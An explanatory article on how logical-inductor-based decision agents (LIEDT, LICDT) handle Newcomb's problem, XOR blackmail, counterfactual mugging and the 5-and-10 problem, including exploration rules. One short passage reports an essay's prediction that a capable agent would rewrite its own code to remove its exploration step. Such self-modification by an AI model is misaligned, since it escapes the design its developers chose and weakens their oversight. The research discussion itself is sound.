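# How decision agents built on logical inductors fare on Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

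## The three problems and what a logical inductor is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. The usual methods assume that the agent already has probabilities for everything relevant to the choice. Researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have studied agents that must learn these probabilities, including those of their own actions. Each agent is a computer program whose behaviour someone else can predict. To find out how such an agent responds to the predictor, the researchers built agents on the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own future behaviour. They then worked out how those agents act in three thought experiments: Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual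 mugging.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain the motive for this kind of work in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They wanted a decision procedure that an artificial system could approximate, and they argued that neither of the two standard theories describes one. They thought it more promising to choose a whole policy instead of a single act, and to reason about what would follow if a program's output were different from its actual output.

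### Three problems with a predictor

Philosophers call problems of this kind Newcomblike. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* defines them as problems in which an agent's decision can correlate with events outside the agent that its action does not physically cause. In the three problems here, the correlation comes from a predictor, often called Omega.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the oldest of the three. As *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose earlier forecasts were right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. By the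 time the agent chooses, she has left and the contents of B are fixed.

XOR blackmail is named after the exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the agent will pay on reading the letter, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. The letter explains all this, and the question is whether an agent that receives it should pay.

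"Blackmail" is a slightly misleading name, since the predictor neither brings termites nor removes them. The agent's disposition affects only when it gets a letter. An agent that pays gets one when its house is sound, and an agent that refuses gets one when its house is infested. If q is the chance of termites, the payer expects to lose $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q) and the refuser expects to lose $1,000,000q, so refusing saves $1,000(1 − q) in expectation.

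Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, proposed the third problem. Omega, who is honest and can foresee the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay after Omega explains the arrangement. Nesov stipulates that the deal never recurs, that nothing else in the world depends on the answer, and that the agent had no warning, so it could not have bound itself to pay beforehand. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100.

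That $4,950 depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet. Readers of Nesov's post invented a rival, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only when $4,950(1 − p) exceeds $10,000p, which requires p to be below about one third. An agent that chooses from the standpoint before the toss therefore needs definite beliefs at that point.

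### What causal, evidential and updateless agents do

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses by comparing what each action would cause, holding fixed everything the action does not cause. In Newcomb's problem the agent cannot change what is in B, and whatever the chance that B is full, taking both boxes adds $1,000. So the causal agent takes both boxes, but the predictor typically predicts this and leaves B empty, so the agent typically gets only $1,000. The agent also refuses to pay the blackmailer, because paying does not affect whether there are termites, and refuses to pay Omega on tails, because paying brings it nothing.

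Under evidential decision theory, an agent rates each action by how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken that action. One-boxing is evidence that the predictor filled B, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. The evidential agent therefore one-boxes and usually gets $1,000,000. In XOR blackmail, the same reasoning loses it money. Once it has the letter, it pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound and refusing would be evidence of a million-dollar loss. In counterfactual mugging it refuses to pay. The formulas that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the causal and evidential agents both treat what the agent has observed as settled, so once it has seen tails, learning that it pays would not be good news.

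An updateless agent uses the beliefs it held before the letter came or the coin landed to choose a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible observation. It then follows that policy whatever it observes. It one-boxes, ignores the blackmail letter and pays Omega the $100. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, describes this procedure in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, but warns that it suits a Bayesian agent, which can return to its prior, and that a logical inductor's beliefs do not have that form.

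Philosophers disagree about whether doing well on these problems makes a theory right. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a close relative of the updateless view, functional decision theory, on which the agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor may also be computing. *On Functional Decision Theory* summarises their standard as how good a pattern of behaviour is for the agent who has it. Defenders of causal theory such as James Joyce reply that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted action however the agent arrived at it, so any agent can get the reward by predictably taking one box.

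Evidential reasoning breaks down when an agent is certain of what it will do, a more technical point from the same paper that matters more for a program that has to learn about itself. An agent that gives probability 1 to one-boxing cannot calculate the expected value of two-boxing, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero, so it one-boxes by default. For the same reason, an agent certain that it will two-box does so. With extreme enough starting beliefs, an evidential agent can end up doing anything, and its beliefs about its own action will turn out to be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their formula does not specify how an agent gets consistent beliefs about its own actions, and they assume beliefs that are not extreme.

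### Probabilities for mathematical facts

If the agent is a deterministic program, its action is the output of a computation, and it can be unsure of that output only in the way a person can be unsure of a distant digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty and contrasts it with ordinary, empirical uncertainty. For example, someone who knows a computer's program may be empirically uncertain about its output because an unseen coin toss determines the input, and no amount of thinking will help. If they also know the input, they can work out the output by thinking alone, but they may be logically uncertain until they have had time to do so, for instance if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even.

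Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of doubt. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The traditional argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended those laws by showing that someone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem the bettor doesn't can also set up a sure win. Taken strictly, the argument requires a rational person to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker with limited computing power be able to win without limit.

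### The logical induction criterion

The definition of a logical inductor has three parts. The first is a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs more and more proved sentences over time. A standard example outputs, by day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A "day" here is a step of computation.

On each day n, a market lists a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of the formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. P_n(φ) = 0.75 means that on day n a share in the sentence φ costs 75 cents, and that the reasoner whose beliefs the market represents gives φ a probability of 75%.

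Finally, a trader is a rule that issues buy and sell orders each day based on all the prices up to and including that day's. Only efficient traders count, meaning those that can write their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices.

The simplest trader in the paper buys shares in "1 + 1 = 2". Suppose the market prices this sentence at 50 cents every day, the trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. Before the proof, the trader holds at most nine shares of uncertain value, which cost $4.50, so it can never lose more than that. From day 10, every share is worth $1. By day 100, the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and it gains another 50 cents each day the price stays at 50 cents. A logical inductor can't allow this, so its price for the sentence has to climb towards $1 until the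 trade is no longer profitable.

More generally, a trader's cash and shares on each day can be valued in every way that is consistent, by elementary Boolean logic, with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader can profit from a sentence without determining whether it is true. If φ and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, whatever φ means. Much of the inductor's competence comes from trades like this. Each trader may exploit only one pattern, but the prices have to fit all of the patterns together.

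The ban on sudden jumps is needed because of self-referential sentences. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. It is then worth buying below 50 cents, because it is true, and worth selling at 50 cents or more, because it is false. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. A trader whose orders change continuously has some price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders, holds each to a budget, merges them into one large trader, and uses a fixed-point theorem to find prices at which that trader cannot make unlimited profit.

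### What a logical inductor learns

The 2016 paper derives dozens of theorems from the criterion. Six groups of results matter for the decision agents.

A logical inductor learns to assign high probabilities to theorems that follow a pattern before anyone has proved the individual cases. If an efficient program can write down a list of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows, however hard the theorems are to prove. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n might take until long after day n, yet from some point on, the inductor gives a probability near 1, by day n, to the sentence that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. The inductor's probabilities act as market prices, and a trader can buy whenever the price of the current sentence falls well below 1, wait for the proof,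 and repeat. If the price kept falling like this for ever, the market's losses to the trader would grow without limit.

On sequences of sentences that look random, the inductor's probabilities approach the frequency of true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if every efficient method of selecting a subsequence, even one that uses the market's own prices, yields sentences that are true at the same long-run rate p. On such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) tends to p. If there is no shortcut for predicting very distant digits of pi, the inductor gives about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7 until it has the resources to compute it. Some of the decision agents use a pseudorandom rule to decide when to explore, which means taking an action that did not look best in order to learn about it. The parity of a distant digit can also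 serve as Omega's coin.

A calibration theorem also applies to sentences of any kind that the theory can decide. Among those that the inductor prices at about 80%, about 80% will be true in the long run, provided the proportion settles down, which it may not. The paper describes a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true or false together, depending on the parity of a single unpredictable digit. A price of 50% is right for each sentence on its own, but after a block of a billion true sentences, the proportion that are true is far above 50%.

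The inductor also comes to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities. Take an efficiently writable list of sentences φ_1, φ_2, ... and let P_n(φ_n) be the probability the inductor gives the nth sentence on day n. If P_n(φ_n) lies clearly between two bounds, then on that same day the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that it lies between them. If P_n(φ_n) lies clearly outside the bounds, the inductor gives that statement a probability close to 0. The margins and the errors both shrink to zero as n grows. This holds even for paradoxical sentences. If each φ_n is true exactly when P_n(φ_n) is below some threshold p, then P_n(φ_n) converges to p and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of p it will fall on. A decision agent whose action depends on the inductor's probability for that action creates sentences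 of this type.

An agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define them for any quantity X that the theory pins down to a single number between 0 and 1, even if nobody has yet computed the number. The utility of a deterministic agent on a given round is such a quantity, once it has been scaled to fit. The definition adds up the prices of n threshold sentences:

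E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)]

For example, if the prices on day 4 were 90 cents for "X > 0", 60 cents for "X > 1/4", 30 cents for "X > 1/2" and 20 cents for "X > 3/4", they would sum to $2, and a quarter of that sum would give an expectation of 0.5. This threshold method cannot give an expectation above 1. The more obvious method, splitting the range into intervals and weighting each by its probability, can do so if the inductor has not yet worked out that X has only one value. In the limit, expectations from the threshold method add and scale as ordinary averages do.

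Conditional probability follows the textbook formula, P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ), with two changes. The definition caps the ratio at 1, because early on the inductor may not have learned how "and" works for a particular pair of sentences. It might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, which would give a conditional probability of 1,200%. If ψ has price zero, the definition sets the conditional probability to 1 by convention. By the main theorem on conditionals, the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. So if ψ does not contradict the theory, the conditional probabilities have all the good properties above.

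### Guarantees in the limit, and the step to decisions

None of these theorems guarantees anything about a particular day. A property that holds "in a timely manner", in the paper's phrase, holds from some day onwards, but there is no computable bound on when that day comes. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because any finite number of bad days has no effect on whether the criterion is met. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Results about agents that use P_n therefore describe how they behave eventually, after a learning period of unknown length.

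Garrabrant and colleagues say explicitly that their algorithm is not a decision-maker. It cannot focus on the questions that bear on a choice. They discuss the idea that an agent with limited resources might consult an inductor about where to spend its computing time, but they call it "purely speculative".

Garrabrant and colleagues are just as cautious about conditionals on false sentences, which is a problem because an agent needs them. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unexpected kind. Once the theorem was proved, strict logic allowed any conclusion to follow from its falsity. Similarly, an inductor's conditional probabilities may well be sensible before the deductive process settles a sentence. They see intuitive reasons to expect this, but have no theorem showing it. As the price of a false sentence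 goes to zero, the conditional probability becomes a ratio of two numbers approaching zero, and the criterion does not fix its value.

An agent that will take only box B must still estimate the value of taking both, even though the sentence "the agent takes both" is false. Yudkowsky and Soares had the same difficulty with functional decision theory. They considered having the agent condition on its decision function giving a different output, but found no formal definition of probability conditional on a false logical sentence. They instead assumed that someone gives the agent a map of what depends on what. A logical inductor does give such a probability on day n, as long as the false sentence still has a positive price. But the 2016 theorems don't guarantee that this probability is a good guide to what two-boxing would have earned unless the agent sometimes takes both boxes and sees the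 result, so agents built on inductors explore.

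## How the agents choose and why they must explore

The simplest way to turn a logical inductor into a decision-maker is to have it estimate the utility of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. Scott Garrabrant showed in 2017 that such an agent can settle permanently on the worse of two options, even when it only has to pick the larger of two sums of money. The standard fix is to make the agent explore.

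### The choice between 5 and 10

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* sets up a sequence of agents A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on. Each agent outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of its output: U_n = A_n/10. So 5 is worth 0.5 and 10 is worth 1. Agent A_n consults the inductor after n steps and follows this rule:

- output 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10);
- otherwise, output 10.

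The outputs ought to converge to 10. With some logical inductors they converge to 5 instead, and Garrabrant describes how to build one.

He starts from an inductor much like the standard one, but gives a single trader most of the money. This trader spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that lapse if some condition fails. A trader can assemble one from ordinary shares. Suppose the probability of X given C is 30%, and the trader wants to bet against X if C is true. It sells one share of "X and C" and uses the proceeds to buy 0.3 of a share of C. If C is false, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If C is true, the trader collects 30 cents, but must pay $1 if X is also true.

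The wealthy trader uses such contracts to hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0. Other traders may want to bet against it, but they have too little money to move the prices much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and outputs 5. The contracts conditional on 5 were accurately priced, because taking 5 does pay 0.5, and the contracts conditional on 10 lapse. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same on every later round. Garrabrant assumes here that the deductive process works out A_n and U_n before round n + 1. If it takes longer, the trader can use rounds spaced further apart.

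None of this contradicts the theorems about what inductors learn. The sentence "A_n = 10" is false on every round, so its price tends to zero. Taking 10 implies a utility of 1, but the theorems only require the difference between the prices of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" and "A_n = 10" to tend to zero. If "A_n = 10" has a probability of one in a million and the combined sentence one in a hundred million, the two differ by less than a millionth, but their ratio, the conditional probability, is 1% when it should be 100%. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay critical of these agents, argues more broadly that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the estimates, so conditional estimates get worse as the condition gets less likely, well before its probability reaches zero.

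In a reply to Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that this particular example can be fixed by requiring the inductor's prices to obey propositional logic at every step and give probability 1 to everything already proved. There is a short proof that A_n = 10 implies U_n = 1, so the expected utility of taking 10 would have to be 1, and the agent would take it. But Eisenstat regards the example as an illustration. These agents are meant for problems where the agent can't find a proof linking actions to utilities and has to generalise from earlier cases, and the extra constraint doesn't help in this way on those problems.

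Garrabrant's construction also shows only that the definition of a logical inductor permits this failure, not that a typical inductor would fail. Eisenstat says the dynamics of inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often fall back on something like worst-case analysis, assuming a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expects the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he calls that a difficult question.

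### The same failure without a market

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that makes the same mistake using proofs alone. The paper surveys the problems of agents that are part of the environment they reason about. This agent gets as many dollars as it outputs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I output 5 I get x, and if I output 10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

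Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5 it gets 5, and if it outputs 10 it gets 0". Suppose P had a proof. A long enough search would find it, and the agent would output 5. The first half of P would then be true, because the agent would get 5. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not output 10, and an if-then statement with a false premise is true. The agent's logic can carry out this argument, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and outputs 5.

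Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of mistake a "spurious counterfactual", in which a low estimate for an action keeps the agent from taking it and so prevents any correction. They also explain why a little uncertainty isn't enough to prevent the mistake. An agent that almost always takes the left-hand path may believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The expected utility it calculates for going right is then that of a malfunctioning machine. If it always goes left because of that figure, its reasoning has failed.

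A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders who bet on every action, to keep the market's probability for each one above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that this would not hurt the wealthy trader, whose contracts on the 10 lapse unless the agent takes it. The trader loses no money just because the market believes the agent might take the 10. Eisenstat concluded that the agent must sometimes actually take it.

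### Two exploration rules

An agent with access to a coin could explore at random. A deterministic program needs a substitute, and a logical inductor can supply one, because some sentences about its own prices are ones it cannot predict well. One exploration rule uses a sentence S_n that refers to its own probability:

S_n is true if and only if P_n(S_n) < ε.

The agent explores on round n when S_n is true. It then takes whichever action it least expects to take given that it is exploring, so that no action goes untried. In the long run, it takes each action on at least about ε/|A| of rounds, where |A| is the number of actions. With ε at 2% and two actions, that is 1% each.

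Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of paradoxical sentences like S_n converges to the threshold, so the inductor can't do much better than assign probability ε to exploration. With ε at 2%, traders would profit by selling S_n if its price stayed at 5 cents, and by buying it if the price stayed at 1 cent. No efficient trader can pick out rounds on which exploration is reliably more likely than ε, because doing so would let it make money in a way the inductor's prices rule out.

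This unpredictability has two limits. First, the guarantee concerns long-run averages, so exploration may come in clumps. The proportion of rounds on which the agent has explored comes arbitrarily close to ε again and again, but need not converge to ε. Second, the guarantee holds only against efficient predictors. Anyone with the computing power to run the inductor through step n can calculate P_n(S_n) exactly and see whether the agent will explore, which matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem.

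Garrabrant's post uses the other rule, the probabilistic chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action to which it gives a probability below ε. The agent that chooses between 5 and 10 then becomes:

- output 5 if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε;
- otherwise, output 10 if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε;
- otherwise, output 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10);
- otherwise, output 10.

The name comes from the chicken rule for proof-based agents. If such an agent can prove that it will take some action, the rule tells it to take a different one. If the agent's logic is consistent, it never finds such a proof, so it never has to apply the rule. But an agent built on an inductor does have to take the unlikely action from time to time.

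Exploration eventually bankrupts the wealthy trader, however much money it has. Suppose the trader again holds the expected utility of the 10 near zero, so that the agent prefers the 5. The probability of "A_n = 10" falls, but once it is below ε the agent outputs 10. While the agent prefers the 5, the sentence is therefore true exactly when its own probability is below ε, just like S_n, and its probability settles at ε. On roughly that share of rounds the agent takes the 10 and gets a utility of 1, and the trader has to pay out on contracts that it sold for almost nothing. The agent never stops exploring, so these losses continue until the trader's money is gone. Other traders then bid the expected utility of the 10 up towards 1, and from then on the agent takes the 10 on all but a proportion ε of rounds.

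Exploring on a fixed timetable would not work. If the agent took the 10 on every hundredth round, the wealthy trader could skip those rounds and bet on the other ninety-nine, where its contracts would always lapse. Demski and Garrabrant explain the problem in terms of learning. An agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat the current round as a different kind of case, to which the lessons of exploration don't apply. *Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore among whole policies in a way others can predict, an idea that belongs with the later discussion of policy selection.

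### LIEDT and LICDT

The two standard agents differ only in what they condition on. When its exploration rule doesn't fire, LIEDT takes the action a with the highest value of

E_n(U_n | A_n = a),

and LICDT takes the action with the highest value of

E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

LIEDT, the logical-inductor version of evidential decision theory, estimates its expected utility given that it takes an action, for whatever reason. LICDT, which is meant as a version of causal decision theory, counts only the cases in which it takes the action as exploration. Exploration gives each action a positive probability, so both expectations are well defined.

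Conditioning on exploration was meant to work like a randomised trial. People who choose to take a medicine may differ in other ways from people who don't, so researchers assign the medicine at random to isolate its effect. Similarly, an agent's deliberate choice may be correlated with a prediction of that choice. If nothing in the environment can foresee when the agent will explore, the results of exploration are free of that correlation and reflect only the action's effects. This was supposed to stop LICDT from one-boxing merely because one-boxing is evidence that the opaque box is full. If a predictor can foresee exploration, the correlation returns.

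LIEDT and LICDT can value the same action very differently. Suppose an agent takes action a deliberately on 99% of rounds, with an average utility of 0.9. It takes a as exploration on another 0.5%, with an average utility of 0.4, and explores into action b on the remaining 0.5%. LIEDT averages over all the rounds on which the agent took a and values it at about 0.90. LICDT uses only the exploration rounds and values a at 0.4. Both give the same estimate for b, because all the evidence about b comes from exploration. Their estimates can therefore differ only for actions that the agent also takes deliberately, and only if the environment gives different utility for the same action depending on why the agent took it. A later section covers such environments.

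The two agents end up behaving alike in simpler problems, such as the choice between 5 and 10, where utility depends only on the action, the utility of each action is the same every round, and no two actions have equal utility. In these problems, exploration makes the inductor's utility estimates arbitrarily accurate. Once the estimates are accurate enough to rank the actions correctly, both agents take the best action except when exploring.

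LIEDT and LICDT also handle observations in the same way. Whatever the agent sees goes into the deductive process as a sentence, alongside the theorems, and P_n incorporates it before the agent chooses. Neither agent is updateless, so one that has received the blackmailer's letter reasons from beliefs that already include the letter.

### Learning from simpler agents

Formally, each agent in the sequence A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on faces a separate version of the problem, though the sequence is easily misread as one agent learning over many rounds. Agent A_n uses the inductor as it stands after n steps and receives its own utility U_n. Its action does not change the payoffs available to A_{n+1}. The later agent benefits only because the deductive process eventually determines what earlier agents did and what they received, and the inductor generalises from those results.

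An agent can learn about a choice that it faces only once by simulating simpler agents that face the same choice. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* gives the example of an agent with a brain of size 10^1000. It can simulate an agent with a brain of size 10^999 choosing between 5 and 10, and so find out how that agent's action relates to its payoff. Simpler agents like this one do most of the exploration from which an agent learns. On this picture, each agent runs some risk of making an irreversible mistake by exploring, but few will make one. The essay's author grants that an agent could learn faster in this way than the formal set-up suggests, but replies that it wouldn't explore any less, because the exploration rule applies to every agent in the sequence, including those with nothing left to learn.

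### Letting exploration fade away

With a fixed ε, the agent never stops exploring. In the choice between 5 and 10, taking the 5 to explore on 2% of rounds lowers average utility by 0.01 per round. That loss is small, but Garrabrant notes that if an agent faces many different decisions, some actions might be disastrous, and the agent would keep taking them at a rate set by ε.

One remedy is to let the exploration rate fall as n grows, but it can't fall too fast. If the agent explores with probability 2^(−n) on round n, the expected total number of explorations is only 1, and a wealthy trader can afford the loss. A rate of 1/n looks better, because it tends to zero while the expected total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

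Garrabrant pointed out that 1/n fails too, because a trader can choose which rounds to bet on. Suppose the wealthy trader bets against the 10 only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ..., which add up to only 1. Under the probabilistic chicken rule, a second trader can stop the agent from exploring on these rounds by buying shares in "A_n = 10" to hold their price just above 1/n. The shares end up worthless, but their price falls so quickly from one of these rounds to the next that the second trader's total loss is bounded. The agent can then keep taking the 5 on all of these rounds, although it behaves well on most others.

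The agent has to explore infinitely often on every infinite set of rounds that an efficient trader could single out. Garrabrant's solution, density-zero exploration, does this while the overall exploration rate falls to zero. It gives each infinite, efficiently computable set of rounds X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the k-th round in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring, and the agent adds up the contributions from every set that contains the round. The exploration probabilities over the rounds in X therefore sum to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. As a result, a trader who keeps betting against a good action on that set should eventually run out of money. The probability of exploring on round n still tends to zero, because k grows for each set as the rounds go by. If actions have only short-term effects, the agent's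 behaviour approaches the best available.

A later post raised a problem with slow feedback. The natural way to prove that the agent explores infinitely often on some set of rounds is to suppose that it doesn't, then find a trader that gets rich by selling shares in the sentence that the agent will explore. Such a share sells for about 1/k on the k-th round of the set, so the trader's total income would be infinite. But if it takes a very long time to find out whether the agent explored, a trader that keeps selling in the meantime has possible debts that grow without limit. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may trade so rarely that its total income stays finite.

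That post has since been marked as deprecated by its author, because a mild assumption removes the problem. The assumption is that the result of every round arrives within some delay, however long, that the inductor can calculate in reasonable time. One can then pick rounds from the original set that are far enough apart for each result to be known before the next chosen round begins. On these rounds, a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues guarantees that the inductor's probabilities are unbiased in the long run. If the agent explores infinitely often on the chosen rounds, it also does so on the original set.

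### Actions that cannot be undone

Density-zero exploration doesn't help with an action that destroys all value forever. The agent must never take such an action, but the method works by having it take every action infinitely often. *Musings on Exploration* makes this objection with three examples: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that explored such an action on 0.5% of rounds, as if at random, would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

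The formal set-up hides this danger because it scores every round separately. After a catastrophe on round 10, the agent loses only its utility for that round, and round 11 begins as if nothing had happened. The essay concludes that this is the wrong setting for studying exploration. It favours an agent that explores only when it expects the knowledge gained to be worth more than the utility lost, and when it doesn't believe that the action leads to an irreversible trap. The essay's model for such an agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans ahead by weighing all the computable environments it might be in. However, AIXI can get stuck much as the 5-and-10 agent does. If its prior gives enough weight to a world that punishes every departure from a fixed list of actions, it follows the list for ever and never finds out whether a departure would really be punished.

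The essay suggests that the agent should defer to a human early on, whenever it suspects a trap, and later rely on indirect evidence, such as small tests and modelling that show a full nuclear launch would be dangerous. A commenter objects that such evidence may not exist. For instance, the only experiment that could reveal which of several physical theories is true might risk destroying everything. The commenter thinks designers can realistically aim for no more than an agent that acts optimally given the designers' own beliefs.

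The essay also predicts that a capable agent would rewrite itself to remove its exploration step. Another commenter doubts this, arguing that if exploration is what lets the agent reason sensibly about the actions it doesn't take, an agent that understood this would have reason to keep it.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, accept Garrabrant's argument that maximising expected utility with an inductor's probabilities fails. They agree that randomising over actions would fix this, but don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomise. Instead of a market in sentences, they use a set of hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward. The agent estimates its reward on each round, and in the long run these estimates must not exceed, on average, the rewards it receives. If a hypothesis's promised reward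 keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended action. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall of actual rewards from promised rewards in those tests grows without limit.

This is enough to solve the choice between 5 and 10. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" is right every time the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent has to estimate its reward at 1, and it can meet that estimate only by taking the 10 on all but a vanishing share of rounds. It doesn't need to keep testing "take the 5 and get 0.5", which promises less than the agent already expects. Irreversible actions remain a problem. If an agent always expects less than the maximum reward, and some hypothesis promises the maximum for launching the missiles, the agent has to test that hypothesis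 infinitely often.

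## Newcomb's problem: one-boxing depends on the predictor's strength

In the choice between 5 and 10, an agent's utility depends only on what it does. In Newcomb's problem, utility also depends on what the predictor expected, so what an agent learns by exploring depends on whether the predictor predicted the exploration. An agent built on a logical inductor takes both boxes if the predictor is no better than the agent at predicting the agent's actions, and takes one box if the predictor predicts them perfectly. This is true of both LIEDT and LICDT, although LIEDT was meant to be an evidential agent and LICDT a causal one.

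### A predictor with the agent's own beliefs

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, formalised Newcomb's problem by having the predictor use the same inductor as the agent. Let A_n = 1 mean that the agent takes one box and A_n = 2 that it takes both. Its utility is

U_n = 10·P_n(A_n = 1) − I(A_n = 1),

where I(A_n = 1) is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor puts up to 10 in the opaque box, in proportion to the probability that P_n gives to one-boxing. The transparent box holds 1. The formula counts leaving that box behind as a loss of 1, which lowers every payoff by the same amount and has no effect on the choice.

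If the agent one-boxes on a proportion p of rounds and the predictor's probability matches, its average utility is 10p − p = 9p. Always one-boxing therefore yields 9, and always two-boxing yields 0. An agent could get 10 on a round by two-boxing when the predictor assigned probability 1 to one-boxing, but it can't do this regularly because the inductor would learn the pattern.

Demski proved that LIEDT nevertheless comes to two-box on every round except when it explores. Write P for P_n(A_n = 1). A logical inductor comes to know its own current probabilities, so on day n it is almost certain that P lies in some very narrow range. Conditioning on the agent's action hardly changes this. If the inductor gives a 0.01% chance to P being outside the range, then conditional on an action that has a probability of 1%, that chance is at most 1%, and it goes to zero as n grows. The argument needs exploration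 here, since otherwise the probability of the action might shrink just as fast as the error. The two conditional expectations therefore get closer and closer to these values:

- E_n(U_n | A_n = 1) ≈ 10P − 1
- E_n(U_n | A_n = 2) ≈ 10P

Demski's proof leaves out the factor of 10 here, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Two-boxing looks better by 1 whatever P is. Once the errors are small enough, the agent two-boxes whenever it isn't exploring. The same argument works for LICDT, because also conditioning on exploration doesn't change P.

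With ε at 0.02, exploration makes the agent one-box on about 1% of rounds, so P settles near 0.01. The agent gets about 0.1 when it two-boxes, and 0.09 on average. A reliable one-boxer gets 9, or 8.91 on average if exploration makes it two-box on 1% of rounds.

Garrabrant's version, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, reuses the agent that outputs 5 or 10 and gives it a different utility:

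U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n(A_n = 5))/1000.

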